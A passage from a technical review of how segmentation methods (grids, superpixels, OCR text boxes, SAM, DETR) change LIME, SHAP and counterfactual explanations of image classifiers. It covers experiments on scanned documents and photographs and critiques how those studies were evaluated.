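| Grid, values blended at the borders | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC, values blended at the borders | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

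When every pixel in a segment has the same value, as in ordinary LIME, replacing the grid with SLIC adds 2.2 to 2.9 points. Switching among the four formulas changes the result by about 1 point, so the choice of segmenter matters more than the choice between LIME and SHAP.

SLIC's advantage over the grid shrinks to between 1.0 and 1.6 points when pixels near a border take a weighted average of the neighbouring segments' values. The four formulas then differ by 1.2 or 1.3 points. Blending helps the grid more than it helps SLIC, presumably because a grid's borders are arbitrary and blurring them does little harm.

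Sampling mattered more than either choice. LIME scored 25.8 with thousands of random copies of each picture, but 6.8 with 50. A regression with 49 segments and a constant has 50 numbers to estimate, so 50 copies leave no extra data to average out the noise. RISE, which only takes averages, still scored 16.0 with 50 copies. The kind of copy also mattered. When Pihlgren and Främling started with copies in which almost nothing or almost everything was covered, as SHAP software does by default, RISE scored 17.8 even at the largest sample size, compared with 25.6 for random copies.

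The scores in the table are averages over all of these sampling schemes, including the poor ones, so the benefit of SLIC could be larger or smaller for a user who can run thousands of random copies. The experiment also covers only one grid and one SLIC setting, with no Quickshift and no pretrained segmenter.

Highlighted regions can change a lot even when the maps' quality scores differ by only two or three points. For example, if a classifier needs both the neck and the body to recognize a guitar, a map that ranks the neck first can get the same score as one that ranks the body first.

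### Text boxes on scanned pages

Superpixel methods group neighbouring pixels of similar colour, so they may be poorly suited to black print on white paper. Telnoff and colleagues tested them on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letters and invoices. They trained a ResNet-50 on the collection and used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confuses. They filled the hidden superpixels with black.

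They compared SLIC and Quickshift with a plain grid and with boxes from text-recognition software. In some versions, they also treated the area between the text boxes as one segment or divided it with a grid.

They measure consistency as the average rank correlation between repeated runs of LIME on the same page, where 1 means that every run ranks the segments in the same order. R² is the share of the variation in the classifier's scores that LIME's linear model accounts for. A good ranking has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

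| Segments | Consistency | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one segment | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
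| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes beat both superpixel methods on all four measures. Telnoff and colleagues conclude that explanations are more stable when the segments follow the structure of the document. However, the most consistent segments are the 16 cells of the plain grid, which ignore that structure. The grid is a useful control, like the Voronoi cells in MOXIE's comparison of four segmentation methods. Consistency also falls from 0.843 to 0.615 when the grid around the text boxes gets finer, even though the boxes stay the same.

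The number of segments explains this pattern better. Telnoff and colleagues found that consistency falls as the number of segments rises. As a rough calculation, if the differences between coefficients shrink in proportion to the number of segments while the sampling noise stays the same, a correlation of 0.975 with 16 segments would fall to about 0.71 with 64 and 0.50 with 100. This is roughly the range of the two superpixel methods, so the number of segments could account for their results regardless of how well their boundaries fit the page.

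Rank correlation may also overstate the instability a user would notice. It counts every position in the ranking, and a page with a hundred segments probably has dozens with almost no effect, whose order is mostly noise. A user who looks only at the top five segments might see much the same regions each time.

The R² column gives a different order, with Quickshift well ahead of SLIC. Telnoff and colleagues write that document-based segments give a better linear fit than superpixels, but this holds for only three of their seven versions, and the other four fall below Quickshift. A high R² can also come from having many segments. With 1,000 copies and no penalty, as in this experiment, LIME's expected R² is about 0.3 even when it fits 300 segments that have no effect. This may be why R² rises again between the 10 × 10 and the 30 × 10 grid while every sign of a good ranking gets weaker.

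Insertion and deletion scores are easier to interpret together. If LIME ranked the segments at random, the two scores would be equal on average, because both would measure the classifier's confidence with a random selection of segments visible. Insertion minus deletion therefore shows how much better than chance a ranking is. The difference is 0.007 for Quickshift, which is hardly better than chance, 0.285 for SLIC, 0.463 for the plain grid and 0.733 for text boxes. Quickshift's deletion score is low mostly because the classifier loses confidence whichever segments turn black, so it is little evidence of a good ranking.

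These effects are much larger than the two or three points in Pihlgren and Främling's photographs. But text boxes do not guarantee a good ranking. In the row where the rest of the page is one segment, insertion drops from 0.764 to 0.179 and deletion rises from 0.031 to 0.359, even though the text boxes are unchanged. That ranking is worse than chance, although its R² is the highest in the table.

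The blank paper is the likely cause. With text boxes alone, it belongs to no segment. If the software always leaves it white, the classifier sees a fairly normal page with some of the writing blacked out. When the paper is its own segment, about half of LIME's copies show the remaining text on a black background. Part of the advantage of text boxes may therefore come from never covering the background, an effect that depends on the fill color as much as on the segment boundaries. Using a white fill would be a simple way to check.

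Telnoff and colleagues attribute the plain grid's weaker deletion result to its large cells, which mix useful features with background. They quote a deletion score of 0.389, but their table lists 0.126, and 0.389 is the insertion score of a different version. The lower score makes the grid look much less flawed.

### The code in the margin

Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found identification codes on 92% of 11,200 sampled pages. The parties to the tobacco lawsuits had stamped these codes on the pages. Documents with nearby numbers tend to belong to the same category, so a classifier could use the codes as a shortcut. A program given only features of the codes, such as their position and digits, chose the right one of 16 categories 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

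Image classifiers can learn this too. In *The Reality of High Performing Deep Learning Models*, Saifullah, Agne and colleagues (2024) examined ten document classifiers and found that 25 to 50% of predictions on RVL-CDIP depended strongly on features that seemed irrelevant. That figure covers irrelevant features in general, but they singled out the identification codes as a bias built into the collection.

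Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages by hand to see whether LIME would reveal the shortcut. With text boxes as segments, LIME ranked the code as the most important region on 15 pages. With SLIC segments, LIME ranked a segment containing the code in its top five on only 5 of those 15. On the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39 and its lowest was 71, so an analyst who looked at only a handful of highlighted segments would have missed the code.

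This is good evidence that the choice of segmenter can determine whether a person notices the code. It is weaker evidence that text boxes are right and SLIC is wrong, because the 15 pages are the ones on which text boxes ranked the code first. If two equally good segmenters each ranked the code first on a random 15 of the 60 pages, the second would rank it first on only about 4 of the first segmenter's 15 pages, so whichever segmenter was used to select the pages would look better. A fair comparison would report both rankings on all 60 pages, including any on which SLIC ranks the code highly and text boxes don't.

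Text boxes also have a built-in advantage, because the software detects the code as writing and draws a box around it, which lets LIME test the code separately. SLIC doesn't detect writing. This is a good reason to use text boxes if the aim is to find shortcuts in printed text, but they could also miss a shortcut in a logo, a fold or the texture of the paper.

The highlighted regions also depend on the text-recognition software. If it misses a code, that code gets no box, so LIME can't highlight it using text boxes alone. Larson and Leach compared two text-recognition programs and found that their outputs typically shared 9% of their words on handwritten pages. They also expect the programs to disagree more about codes than about body text, since codes are short, often rotated and sometimes stamped over other content. *DocXplain* (Saifullah, Agne and colleagues, 2024) avoids text recognition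 for this reason. It thickens the dark marks on a page until nearby ones merge, treats each connected blob as a segment and divides the background with a grid. It varies the amount and direction of thickening to produce segments at three levels of detail, then adds up the resulting maps.

It is not entirely clear why SLIC ranks the code so low. Telnoff and colleagues suggest that it merges the code with the surrounding paper, which dilutes the code's importance. But as in the earlier example of a printed code, a merged segment keeps the code's full credit unless something else in the segment has the opposite effect on the score, or the large black patch itself raises the score.

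Splitting is a more likely explanation for some pages. If the classifier needs the whole code and SLIC cuts it into three pieces, each piece gets only about a quarter of the credit, as in the shape-detector example. Sampling noise could explain the rest of the low ranking. A rank of 71 requires at least 71 segments, and with that many, small coefficients are hard to tell apart from random ones. Running SLIC with far more copies would show how much of the low ranking is due to noise.

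### Erasing the code directly

Neither ranking measures how much the classifier depends on the code on each page, because both come from LIME. A direct test is to erase only the code, fill the gap with white and query the classifier again. This takes one extra query per page and doesn't use SLIC or text boxes as segmenters. Erasing an equally large patch elsewhere on the page would show whether the code matters more than another change of the same size.

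With that result for all 60 pages, one could count how often each segmenter highlights the code when the classifier depends on it and when it doesn't. All 15 pages might be correct detections, or some might be false alarms. For instance, filling a text box with black leaves a dark bar in the margin, and the classifier might react to the bar rather than to the missing digits.

Larson and Leach erased the codes from all 40,000 test pages, but they measured accuracy and did not compare explanations. The accuracy of their own ResNet-50 fell from 90.9% to 87.7%. To check whether the erasing itself damaged the pages, they also tested models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP. Five of these became more accurate, by 0.3 to 1.8 points. Another lost 0.6 points, all of it on folder covers, where the code is often one of the few marks on the page. The networks trained on RVL-CDIP therefore lost accuracy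 mainly because they had learned to use the codes.

A loss of 3.2 points in accuracy is compatible with text boxes ranking the code first on 15 of 60 pages. A code can be the most influential region on a page without being decisive, because the rest of the page may be enough to keep the predicted class the same. Accuracy also hides some changes, since a prediction that becomes correct cancels out one that becomes wrong. Only the change in the classifier's score on each page would show whether LIME's ranking was right.

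Larson and Leach's results also suggest that the test sample should include many pages whose content does not clearly support one category. Erasing the codes lowered the image classifiers' scores by 11.6 to 18.3 points on these pages, compared with 2.2 to 3.6 points on the rest. Such a sample would contain more cases in which the code determines the prediction, so it would test each segmenter better.

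Telnoff and colleagues stopped at 60 pages because finding and checking the codes by hand took so much work. Larson and Leach have since released a detector that finds about 97% of the codes, and versions of the pages with the codes erased, so the same comparison could now cover thousands of pages.

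## How much do explanations change between pretrained segmentation models?

With a pretrained segmenter, the explanation depends both on where the model draws its boundaries and on the program that turns the model's masks into a partition. Knab and colleagues built such a program, DSEG-LIME, and ran it with SAM, SAM 2 and DETR.

### Turning SAM's masks into a partition

DSEG-LIME starts from SAM's automatic masks and discards every one smaller than 500 pixels. It then arranges the remaining masks in a tree. Mask B goes under mask A if a large enough share of B lies inside A, that is, if

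|A ∩ B| / |B| ≥ t,

where |B| is the number of pixels in B and t is a threshold. A tyre's mask therefore goes under the mask of its car. By default, LIME uses only the masks at the top of the tree, so the tyre is part of the car. Finally, the program gives any pixels that no mask covers to the nearest segment.

Each of these steps can change the explanation. The 500-pixel limit is 1% of a 224 by 224 pixel picture, but 0.05% of a picture with a million pixels. The 200-pixel printed code from the earlier example would never get its own segment. If it lay on a background that no other mask covered, its pixels would be assigned to the nearest object, and LIME would attribute the code's effect to that object.

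The threshold t matters when a part's mask extends beyond the mask of the whole object. If 95% of the tyre's mask lies inside the car's, the tyre is absorbed into the car's segment at t = 0.9 but becomes a separate segment at t = 0.97. If the classifier needs both the tyre and the car, this separation would reduce the car's coefficient by about half, as in the shape-detector example. Two masks that overlap by only a third both stay at the top of the tree, and the published pseudocode doesn't specify which of them gets the shared pixels.

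Filling gaps from the nearest segment attaches pieces of background to objects. Knab and colleagues accept that this makes the segments less distinct. Shlapentokh-Rothman and colleagues, who used SAM's masks for recognition rather than explanations, instead run SLIC with about 50 superpixels and keep the pieces that cover at least 300 pixels of the area SAM missed. This adds an average of 15 regions per picture. A strip of sky that SAM missed then becomes its own segment, which LIME can test separately, instead of being merged into the segment next to it.

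Knab and colleagues tried size limits from 100 to 2,000 pixels. Higher limits left fewer segments and more empty space, so they chose 500 pixels as a compromise. They counted segments and gaps in this experiment but did not check whether the highlighted regions changed.

*Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) found that SAM's automatic masks left large parts of a picture uncovered, and that the best settings for SAM 2 differed from picture to picture. The partition also depends on the program around the model, so "segmented with SAM 2" does not fully describe it. *Remote SAMsing* (2026) runs SAM 2 over aerial images in several passes and compares the result with SamGeo2, an existing tool that lacks these passes. SamGeo2 recovered only 7 to 29% of the marked objects, and its boundaries matched the true outlines about as poorly as those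 of SLIC and Felzenszwalb's method.

### SAM against superpixels on 100 pictures

In their main experiment, Knab and colleagues explained the predictions of EfficientNetB4, a standard image classifier, for 97 photographs and 3 generated pictures. They adjusted SLIC, Quickshift, Felzenszwalb's method and Watershed to produce about as many segments as SAM, which produced an average of 21 per picture. LIME made 256 altered copies of each picture by replacing segments with mean colours. Each explanation consisted of at most three segments, all with coefficients more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average.

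Besides a check with randomised weights, they asked two simple questions about each explanation. The deletion check asks whether the predicted class changes when the explanation is removed. The preservation check asks whether the class stays the same when only the explanation is left. Unlike the deletion and insertion tests described earlier, these checks have a yes-or-no answer for each picture. Knab and colleagues repeated them with three other classifiers: ResNet-101, a vision transformer (ViT) and ConvNeXt. These are the numbers of pictures, out of 100, that passed with ordinary LIME:

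| Classifier | Deletion: SAM | Deletion: SLIC | Deletion: Quickshift | Preservation: SAM | Preservation: SLIC | Preservation: Quickshift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB4 | 72 | 39 | 33 | 77 | 74 | 68 |
| ResNet-101 | 56 | 40 | 31 | 48 | 42 | 26 |
| ViT | 82 | 74 | 62 | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| ConvNeXt | 67 | 64 | 62 | 46 | 43 | 27 |

For EfficientNetB4, SAM and SLIC differ by 33 pictures on the deletion check, far more than chance would produce. They differ by only 3 on the preservation check, where Watershed did slightly better than both, with 79.

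In the deletion check, the result of 72 against 39 is the most favourable to SAM among the four classifiers. The gap shrinks to 16 pictures with ResNet-101, 8 with the transformer and 3 with ConvNeXt. Knab and colleagues suggest that their method has less of an advantage when the classifier takes small pictures, as ResNet does. That can't be the whole reason, because the transformer takes pictures of 384 by 384 pixels.

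The size of the explanations does not account for the gap for EfficientNetB4 either. They covered 17% of the picture on average with SAM, 15% with SLIC and 12% with Quickshift. A more likely reason is that each explanation is limited to three segments. SAM tends to put a whole dog in one segment, so removing the explanation removes the dog. SLIC may divide the same dog among several segments, so removing three may leave part of it behind.

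A simplified case shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a picture has 21 segments, that the dog fills *p* of them, and that each of these has the same positive coefficient while all the others have zero. A dog segment is then more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average only if

√((21 − p) / p) > 1.5,

which holds for up to six segments. With six, LIME's explanation shows three and leaves half of the dog in the picture. With seven, none of them passes, although the classifier relies on the dog as much as before. Real coefficients are less even than this, but the rule clearly favours a segmenter that keeps the object in one piece.

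The choice of background also affects how SAM and SLIC compare. Knab and colleagues ran a version of the preservation check, called single deletion, that replaces the less relevant segments with a different background. EfficientNetB4 kept its class in 63 pictures with SAM and 36 with SLIC. SAM's lead was therefore 27 pictures, compared with 3 in the preservation check, although both checks test whether the explanation is enough by itself.

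SAM did worse than SLIC and Watershed in one test, incremental deletion with ordinary LIME. This test removes segments in order of importance until the predicted class changes and adds up the classifier's confidence along the way, so a lower score is better. SAM scored 1.12, compared with 0.81 for SLIC and 0.79 for Watershed. With three variants of LIME that sample or weight the altered copies of the image differently, SAM's score fell to between 0.44 and 0.50, while SLIC's stayed at about 0.81.

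This is odd, because ordinary LIME did about as well as the variants in SAM's deletion check, with 72 pictures against 74. That check depends only on which segments are in the explanation, whereas incremental deletion also depends on their order. Ordinary LIME may therefore have found much the same segments but ranked them badly. The same jump appears with all four classifiers, and with SAM 2 and DETR, but never with superpixels. This suggests that the cause is how DSEG-LIME and ordinary LIME work together rather than the quality of SAM's boundaries.

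### SAM 2 and DETR

Knab and colleagues tested the other two pretrained segmenters on 50 of the pictures, again with EfficientNetB4. The SLIC results are the same in both experiments, so one table can include all three pretrained segmenters. The first three rows show the number of pictures out of 50.

| | SAM 2 | DETR | SLIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation | 39 | 43 | 37 |
| Deletion | 34 | 34 | 21 |
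| Single deletion | 27 | 36 | 18 |
| Average size of explanation | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

DETR looks at least as good as SAM 2 only if we ignore the size of its explanations, which cover 34% of the picture, about twice as much as SAM 2's. A larger explanation has an advantage in every one of these checks because it leaves the classifier more of the picture when kept and takes more away when removed.

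The size of DETR's explanations could easily account for its lead in preservation. The lead is also too small to mean much. Even if those four pictures were the only ones on which the two segmenters differed, chance would produce such a one-sided result one time in eight. In the deletion check, removing SAM 2's explanations changed the class at least as often as removing DETR's, although they covered half as much of the picture.

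Size explains much of the difference between the two pretrained models, but little of the difference between SAM 2 and SLIC superpixels. SAM 2 changed the class in 13 more pictures than SLIC, and the one-percentage-point difference in the average area of their explanations is unlikely to be the reason.

One could test how much of DETR's result comes from size by adding SAM 2's next-ranked segments until its explanations also covered 34% of the picture, then repeating the checks. Knab and colleagues don't report this test, nor do they report the effect of removing random regions of the same size, which would give a baseline for both models.

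They attribute DETR's large explanations to poorer segmentation, and note that its segments often don't match what a person would pick out. DETR's fixed list of labels may be part of the cause, because it may merge objects that aren't on the list with their surroundings. The full set of images includes a gorilla, a lobster and a trombone, none of which is a category in COCO, the dataset used to train DETR to segment.

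The sizes also limit how much the explanations can overlap. The area that two sets of explanations share cannot exceed the total area of the smaller set, and the area they cover together cannot be less than the total area of the larger. Over the 50 pictures, SAM 2's and DETR's explanations can therefore share at most 0.16/0.34, or 47%, of the area they cover between them, and they may share none. The explanations thus highlighted substantially different parts of the pictures, even though the two segmenters tied at 34 in the deletion check.

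Knab and colleagues also write that SAM 2 surpasses the original SAM on most measures, but their tables barely support this. They did not report results for the original SAM with EfficientNetB4 on the smaller set. As percentages of each set, SAM 2 scored 78% for preservation and 68% for deletion, compared with 77% and 72% for SAM. They show individual pictures in which SAM 2 found better segments, but add that SAM could produce similar segments with other settings.

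### Whole objects, parts and a hermit crab

DSEG-LIME can also run at depth two of the tree, where it divides the segments that scored highest in the first round into their parts and runs LIME again. In a picture of an airliner, the first round highlights the whole plane and the second highlights the fuselage. A banana has no parts in the tree, so its explanation stays the same.

The benefit is clearest in an image of a horse-zebra hybrid, which EfficientNetB4 labelled "zebra" with a probability of 0.17. At depth one, LIME highlights the entire animal, which doesn't help explain why the classifier preferred "zebra" to "sorrel", a type of horse. At depth two, it highlights parts with zebra-like patterns.

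But the scores get worse. On the full 100 pictures with EfficientNetB4:

| | Preservation | Deletion | Single deletion | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, depth one | 77 | 72 | 63 | 0.17 |
| SAM, depth two | 63 | 45 | 38 | 0.16 |
| SLIC | 74 | 39 | 36 | 0.15 |

SAM passes the deletion check on 27 fewer pictures when explanations use depth two of its tree instead of depth one, which removes most of its lead over SLIC. The classifier, pictures and masks are the same, and the explanations are almost as large at depth two. This is the paper's best evidence that SAM's advantage comes largely from treating objects as wholes. Depth two still uses SAM's boundaries, but where they divide an object into parts, removing the top few leaves the rest visible.

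The deletion check can fail an accurate explanation, so the lower scores at depth two don't mean it is less informative. For example, a classifier that recognises a zebra from any patch of stripes will keep its answer when only some of the stripes are removed, even if the explanation accurately describes the important part.

Depth two also has a weakness, because it divides only the segments that scored high in the first round. An object whose parts have opposite effects can get a low score, as in the earlier four-cell example, and LIME then never tests the parts separately.

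The description of the second round is also ambiguous. In the text, Knab and colleagues keep the other top-level segments alongside the new parts. In their pseudocode, they keep only the new parts and assign all remaining space to the nearest one, which would attach the sky and the runway to pieces of the plane. The two versions would give LIME very different pictures to test.

SAM can also fail to divide a picture. Knab and colleagues show a hermit crab that is hard to make out against the sand. EfficientNetB4 gave "hermit crab" a probability of 0.17. SAM returned the whole picture as one segment, so LIME could compare only the original with a fully covered copy and could not show which part of the picture mattered. SLIC divided the picture into pieces, and LIME could highlight some of them.

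A user would notice this failure immediately because the highlighted area is the entire picture. They would be less likely to notice if SAM outlined every object neatly but merged a small cue with one of them. SAM learned to find regions that people recognise, and the classifier may use something that people overlook.

### What people preferred

Knab and colleagues also asked 87 people to rank five explanations for each of 20 pictures. Fifty-nine were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and 28 were unpaid volunteers near the research group. Participants saw the classifier's prediction and ranked the explanations from 1, the least effective, to 5. SAM's explanations averaged 4.16, followed by Felzenszwalb's method at 3.25, SLIC at 3.01, Watershed at 2.59 and Quickshift at 1.99. SAM came first in 1,042 of the 1,740 rankings, or 60%.

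This is good evidence that people find explanations easier to read when the segments follow whole objects. It is not evidence about what the classifier used, because the participants could not know that. They saw a label and five highlighted pictures, and the natural choice was the one that outlined the labelled object. For the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, most people would probably have preferred a neat outline of the wolf.

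People's rankings didn't follow the other tests closely either. Watershed had the highest preservation score of all five segmenters and the highest deletion score of the four superpixel methods, but people ranked it second to last. Knab and colleagues say they used both kinds of evaluation because an intuitive explanation may not reflect how the model works.

### Explain Any Concept

*Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) had already combined SAM with Shapley values. Estimating these values by querying the classifier took more than 24 hours per picture, so the method trains a small substitute model for each picture. The substitute takes the list of visible masks, estimates the features that the classifier would compute from them, and passes these to the classifier's own final layer. The method then estimates the Shapley values from 50,000 samples of the substitute.

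Explain Any Concept explains a ResNet-50 and compares its method with several others, including LIME on SLIC superpixels. In the insertion test, where higher is better, its method scored 83.4 on both ImageNet and COCO, while LIME scored 76.6 and 79.0. The differences were smaller in the deletion test, where lower is better. Its method scored 23.8 on ImageNet and 16.6 on COCO, while LIME scored 25.3 and 17.3.

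The improvement may not be due to SAM alone, because the two methods differ in their attribution formula and substitute model as well as their segments, and the tests reveal or cover different regions for each. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues kept SAM and changed only the substitute. The insertion score on ImageNet fell from 81.8 to 50.4 when the substitute no longer shared the classifier's final layer. With a linear substitute, which is close to what LIME uses, the score was 78.1.

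That last figure is the closest available to a score for LIME with SAM's masks, and it is slightly above the 76.6 for LIME with superpixels. On COCO, the order is reversed, with 74.9 for the linear substitute and 79.0 for LIME. Even this comparison is shaky, because the full method's own deletion score on ImageNet is 23.8 in the first experiment and 12.5 in the second. A simple experiment that replaces SAM with SLIC and keeps the substitute and the formula fixed is missing.

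Sun and colleagues also asked six graduate students which of eight explanations they found most understandable. Three students judged each of 200 pictures. At least two of them agreed on 184 pictures, and the majority chose Explain Any Concept for 137 of these. Like the larger study, this one measures how understandable the explanations are.

Sharing a segmenter does not make two explanations the same. Knab and colleagues compared DSEG-LIME using SAM with Explain Any Concept on 50 pictures, this time explaining a ResNet:

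| | DSEG-LIME | Explain Any Concept |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | 20 | 35 |
| Deletion | 27 | 38 |
| Single deletion | 10 | 1 |
| Size of explanation | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Seconds per picture | 8 | 327 |

Explain Any Concept did better in the first two checks, with explanations that covered less than half the area. By the same reasoning as for SAM 2 and DETR, the two sets of explanations can share at most 44% of their combined area, even though SAM supplied the masks for both. Knab and colleagues expected Explain Any Concept to do well here because it uses part of the network it explains, which also means it can't explain every kind of classifier.

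Scores like the one in the single deletion row can depend heavily on the background used. The regions highlighted by Explain Any Concept were enough for the classifier to keep the same class in 35 of 50 pictures against one background, but in only 1 of 50 against another.

### Naming the regions of a finished map

*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) uses a pretrained segmenter only after the attribution has given every pixel a value. It averages the values in each named region, such as "eyes" or "ears", and puts the results in a Segment Attribution Table. Combining the tables for many images shows which parts usually matter for a class.

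For the regions, they used DINO-X, a model that finds objects from text prompts. They asked ChatGPT for twelve typical parts of each class, removed those that were too abstract or hard to detect, and gave DINO-X the rest as prompts. They also widened each mask by two pixels because the attribution maps tended to be highest at the edges of objects. On 100 pictures of chihuahuas, the eyes ranked highest for VGG16, an older ImageNet classifier.

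Replacing DINO-X could change the ranking of parts considerably, as Hinns and Martens acknowledge, even though the pixel map would stay the same. In one of their two ways of combining tables, a part ranks last whenever DINO-X fails to find it. Suppose that DINO-X finds the eyes in only half of the pictures but always finds the other eleven parts, and that the eyes have the highest average whenever it finds them. The eyes then rank 1st in half of the tables and 12th in the rest, so their average rank is 6.5, worse than that of a part that always ranks 3rd. A better detector could move the eyes to 1st place without any change in the classifier.

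For this reason, Hinns and Martens also report the average rank over only the pictures in which DINO-X found the part, along with the number of such pictures. This removes the penalty, but the average then leaves out the pictures in which DINO-X missed the part.

A shared segmenter can also make explanations look more alike than they are. Hinns and Martens tried six attribution methods on the chihuahuas and found that the rankings largely agreed. They warn that the agreement may be misleading, because all six rankings put the same undetected parts last.

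The tables can reveal a shortcut if the segmenter has a label for it. Hinns and Martens trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras, and added a watermark to a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. The watermark stood out clearly in the tables once 15% of the zebra training pictures had one. The classifiers' accuracy was similar on pictures with and without watermarks until that share passed 25%, so the tables revealed the shortcut at a lower share than accuracy did.

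To get this result, they replaced "neck" with "watermark" in the list of prompts. Someone who did not suspect a watermark would have had no reason to make that change, and the same pixel map would then have produced a table of eyes, manes and hooves. Text-recognition software, by contrast, can draw boxes around the printed codes on scanned pages without being told about them.

### Do the explanations overlap?

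Nearly all of these results measure quality by how often an explanation passed a check. They don't show whether two segmenters led to the same highlighted pixels. No comparison published by late 2026 appears to report how much the regions chosen with SAM, SAM 2, SAM 3 or DETR overlap for the same predictions. The two recent segmentation studies discussed earlier don't provide this comparison either, because Chowdhury and Dubey used only rule-based segmenters, and Telnoff and colleagues measured consistency between repeated runs with one segmenter.

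Equal scores are weak evidence of agreement, because two explanations with no pixels in common can both pass the deletion check, as in the guitar example. If the scores differ, at least some of the explanations must differ too. With EfficientNetB4, there must be at least 33 pictures in which removing SAM's explanation changed the class and removing SLIC's did not. The two altered versions of each of those pictures must have differed, but the difference could have been a narrow strip or the whole object.

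*Activation-Deactivation* (2025) measures the overlap between explanations made with different fills using the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. For one network and one attribution method, Grad-CAM, the average score was 0.815 on ImageNet and 0.608 on PASCAL-VOC. The same calculation would work for explanations made with two different segmenters, since it needs only the highlighted pixels.

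The closest existing measurement for segmenters comes from a different kind of explanation. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) explains single neurons in a network by matching where a neuron is active with where named things appear. A neuron might be labeled "(cat and white) or dog". La Rosa and Gilpin computed labels for 512 neurons of a scene classifier, once from hand-drawn masks and once from the masks of CAT-Seg, a pretrained segmenter that accepts arbitrary names.

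They divided each neuron's activity into five ranges. The two sets of explanations agreed least in the strongest range, where they shared 56% of their labels, compared with 86%, 91%, 82% and 70% in the other four ranges, from weakest to strongest. The high agreement for weak activity may not mean much, because the method often assigns a standard label when nothing matches well.

Some of the disagreement is only in naming. One neuron was labelled "CD player" with the human masks and "video player" with CAT-Seg's. But La Rosa and Gilpin found that for 19% of the concepts, the mismatched labels appeared together in at most half of the relevant pictures, so the two explanations often referred to different things.

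The quality scores barely reflected this. In the strongest range, the average overlap between a neuron's active area and its label was 0.070 with human masks and 0.079 with CAT-Seg, although 44% of the labels differed. La Rosa and Gilpin also tested four other pretrained segmenters, and all five scored between 0.064 and 0.082 in that range. They concluded that the quality of the explanations does not strictly depend on the choice of model, but they did not report how many labels the five segmenters had in common.

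## Do different segmenters lead to different counterfactuals?

Removal counterfactuals should be easier to compare across segmenters than heat maps, because one query to the classifier is enough to check whether covering a given set of pixels changes the class. But few experiments have made this comparison. Most counterfactual methods use a single segmenter, and most studies that tried several did not measure whether the same pixels had to change.

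### What SEDC can and cannot find

SEDC, the search method of Vermeire and Martens, takes a partition as input and does not change its boundaries. The chihuahua picture has 37 segments, which allow about 137 billion sets of removed segments. SEDC can find a two-segment explanation with as few as 73 queries, using 37 to test each segment alone and 36 to test the best one paired with each of the others. A five-segment explanation would take at least 175 queries.

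The search keeps a list of the sets it has tried but not yet added segments to, so it can go back to a smaller set if that one lowered the score more. Each round starts from the set on the list that lowered the score most, which SEDC then deletes from the list so that it doesn't start from it again. The search stops after the first round in which a new set changes the class. If several do, SEDC returns the one that lowers the score most. If no set changes the class, only a time limit ends the search.

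An optional last step tests every smaller subset of the explanation's segments, which guarantees that the explanation is irreducible for that partition. This step can be slow. One explanation of a cat picture had 23 segments, and so about 8.4 million subsets.

SEDC always extends the set of covered segments that lowers the score most, so a finer partition can lead it to a worse explanation. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a score of 0.85 and changes its answer when the score falls below 0.5. Covering one eye has no effect, but covering both lowers the score by 0.4. Covering each of four patches of fur lowers it by 0.1. If the eyes are separate segments, SEDC covers all four patches of fur, although covering the two eyes would be enough.

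If one segment contains both eyes, SEDC removes it, the score falls to 0.45, and the search ends after five queries. If each eye has its own segment, removing just one doesn't lower the score, so SEDC starts with a patch of fur. It then adds three more patches and again ends at 0.45. The two explanations share no pixels. The pair of eyes is still a counterfactual under the finer partition, but SEDC never tests it. The optional last step doesn't change this result, because the four patches are irreducible. Covering any three of them leaves the score at 0.55.

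Vermeire and Martens compared segmenters on only one picture, the chihuahua. The explanation still included the nose when they replaced Quickshift with plain squares or SLIC, and when they changed the fill to random pixels or a blur. This is mildly reassuring, but a single picture with one strong cue can't show how often segmenters agree. They don't report how much the three segmenters' explanations overlapped, and they recommend more research on segmentation.

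SEDC would suit a larger comparison well because it involves no random sampling. It always gives the same answer for the same partition, so any difference between two segmenters comes from the segmenters, or from a fill that depends on them. By contrast, when Vermeire and Martens ran LIME ten times on each of 100 cat pictures, on average only 68% of the segments that appeared in any of the ten explanations appeared in all of them. For their Shapley approximation, the figure was 60%. SEDC took an average of 2.8 seconds per picture on a laptop, so 100 pictures would take about five minutes per segmenter.

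A variant called SEDC-T keeps removing segments until the classifier predicts a chosen class, which makes it useful for explaining mistakes. In a picture of a beacon that the classifier labelled "missile", SEDC-T picked out a patch of cloud that looked like an exhaust plume. If the segmenter had put the whole sky in one segment, the explanation would have included all of it, and the resemblance would have been much harder to spot.

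SEDC-T found an explanation within 15 seconds for 1,831 of 2,121 misclassified pictures. Many of the failures were pictures of a computer mouse that the classifier had labelled "desk" or "desktop computer". In one of them, the classifier did not predict "mouse" even when only the segments containing the mouse were left. Vermeire and Martens attribute these failures to the labels, since the pictures show both objects. The segmentation could also contribute if the mouse shares its segments with part of the desk, but they did not repeat the test with another segmenter.

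### MOXIE keeps segments instead of removing them

MOXIE, the method of Chowdhury and Dubey, searches for small sets of segments that preserve the prediction when black covers everything else. It judges each set on two objectives and tries to make both as small as possible:

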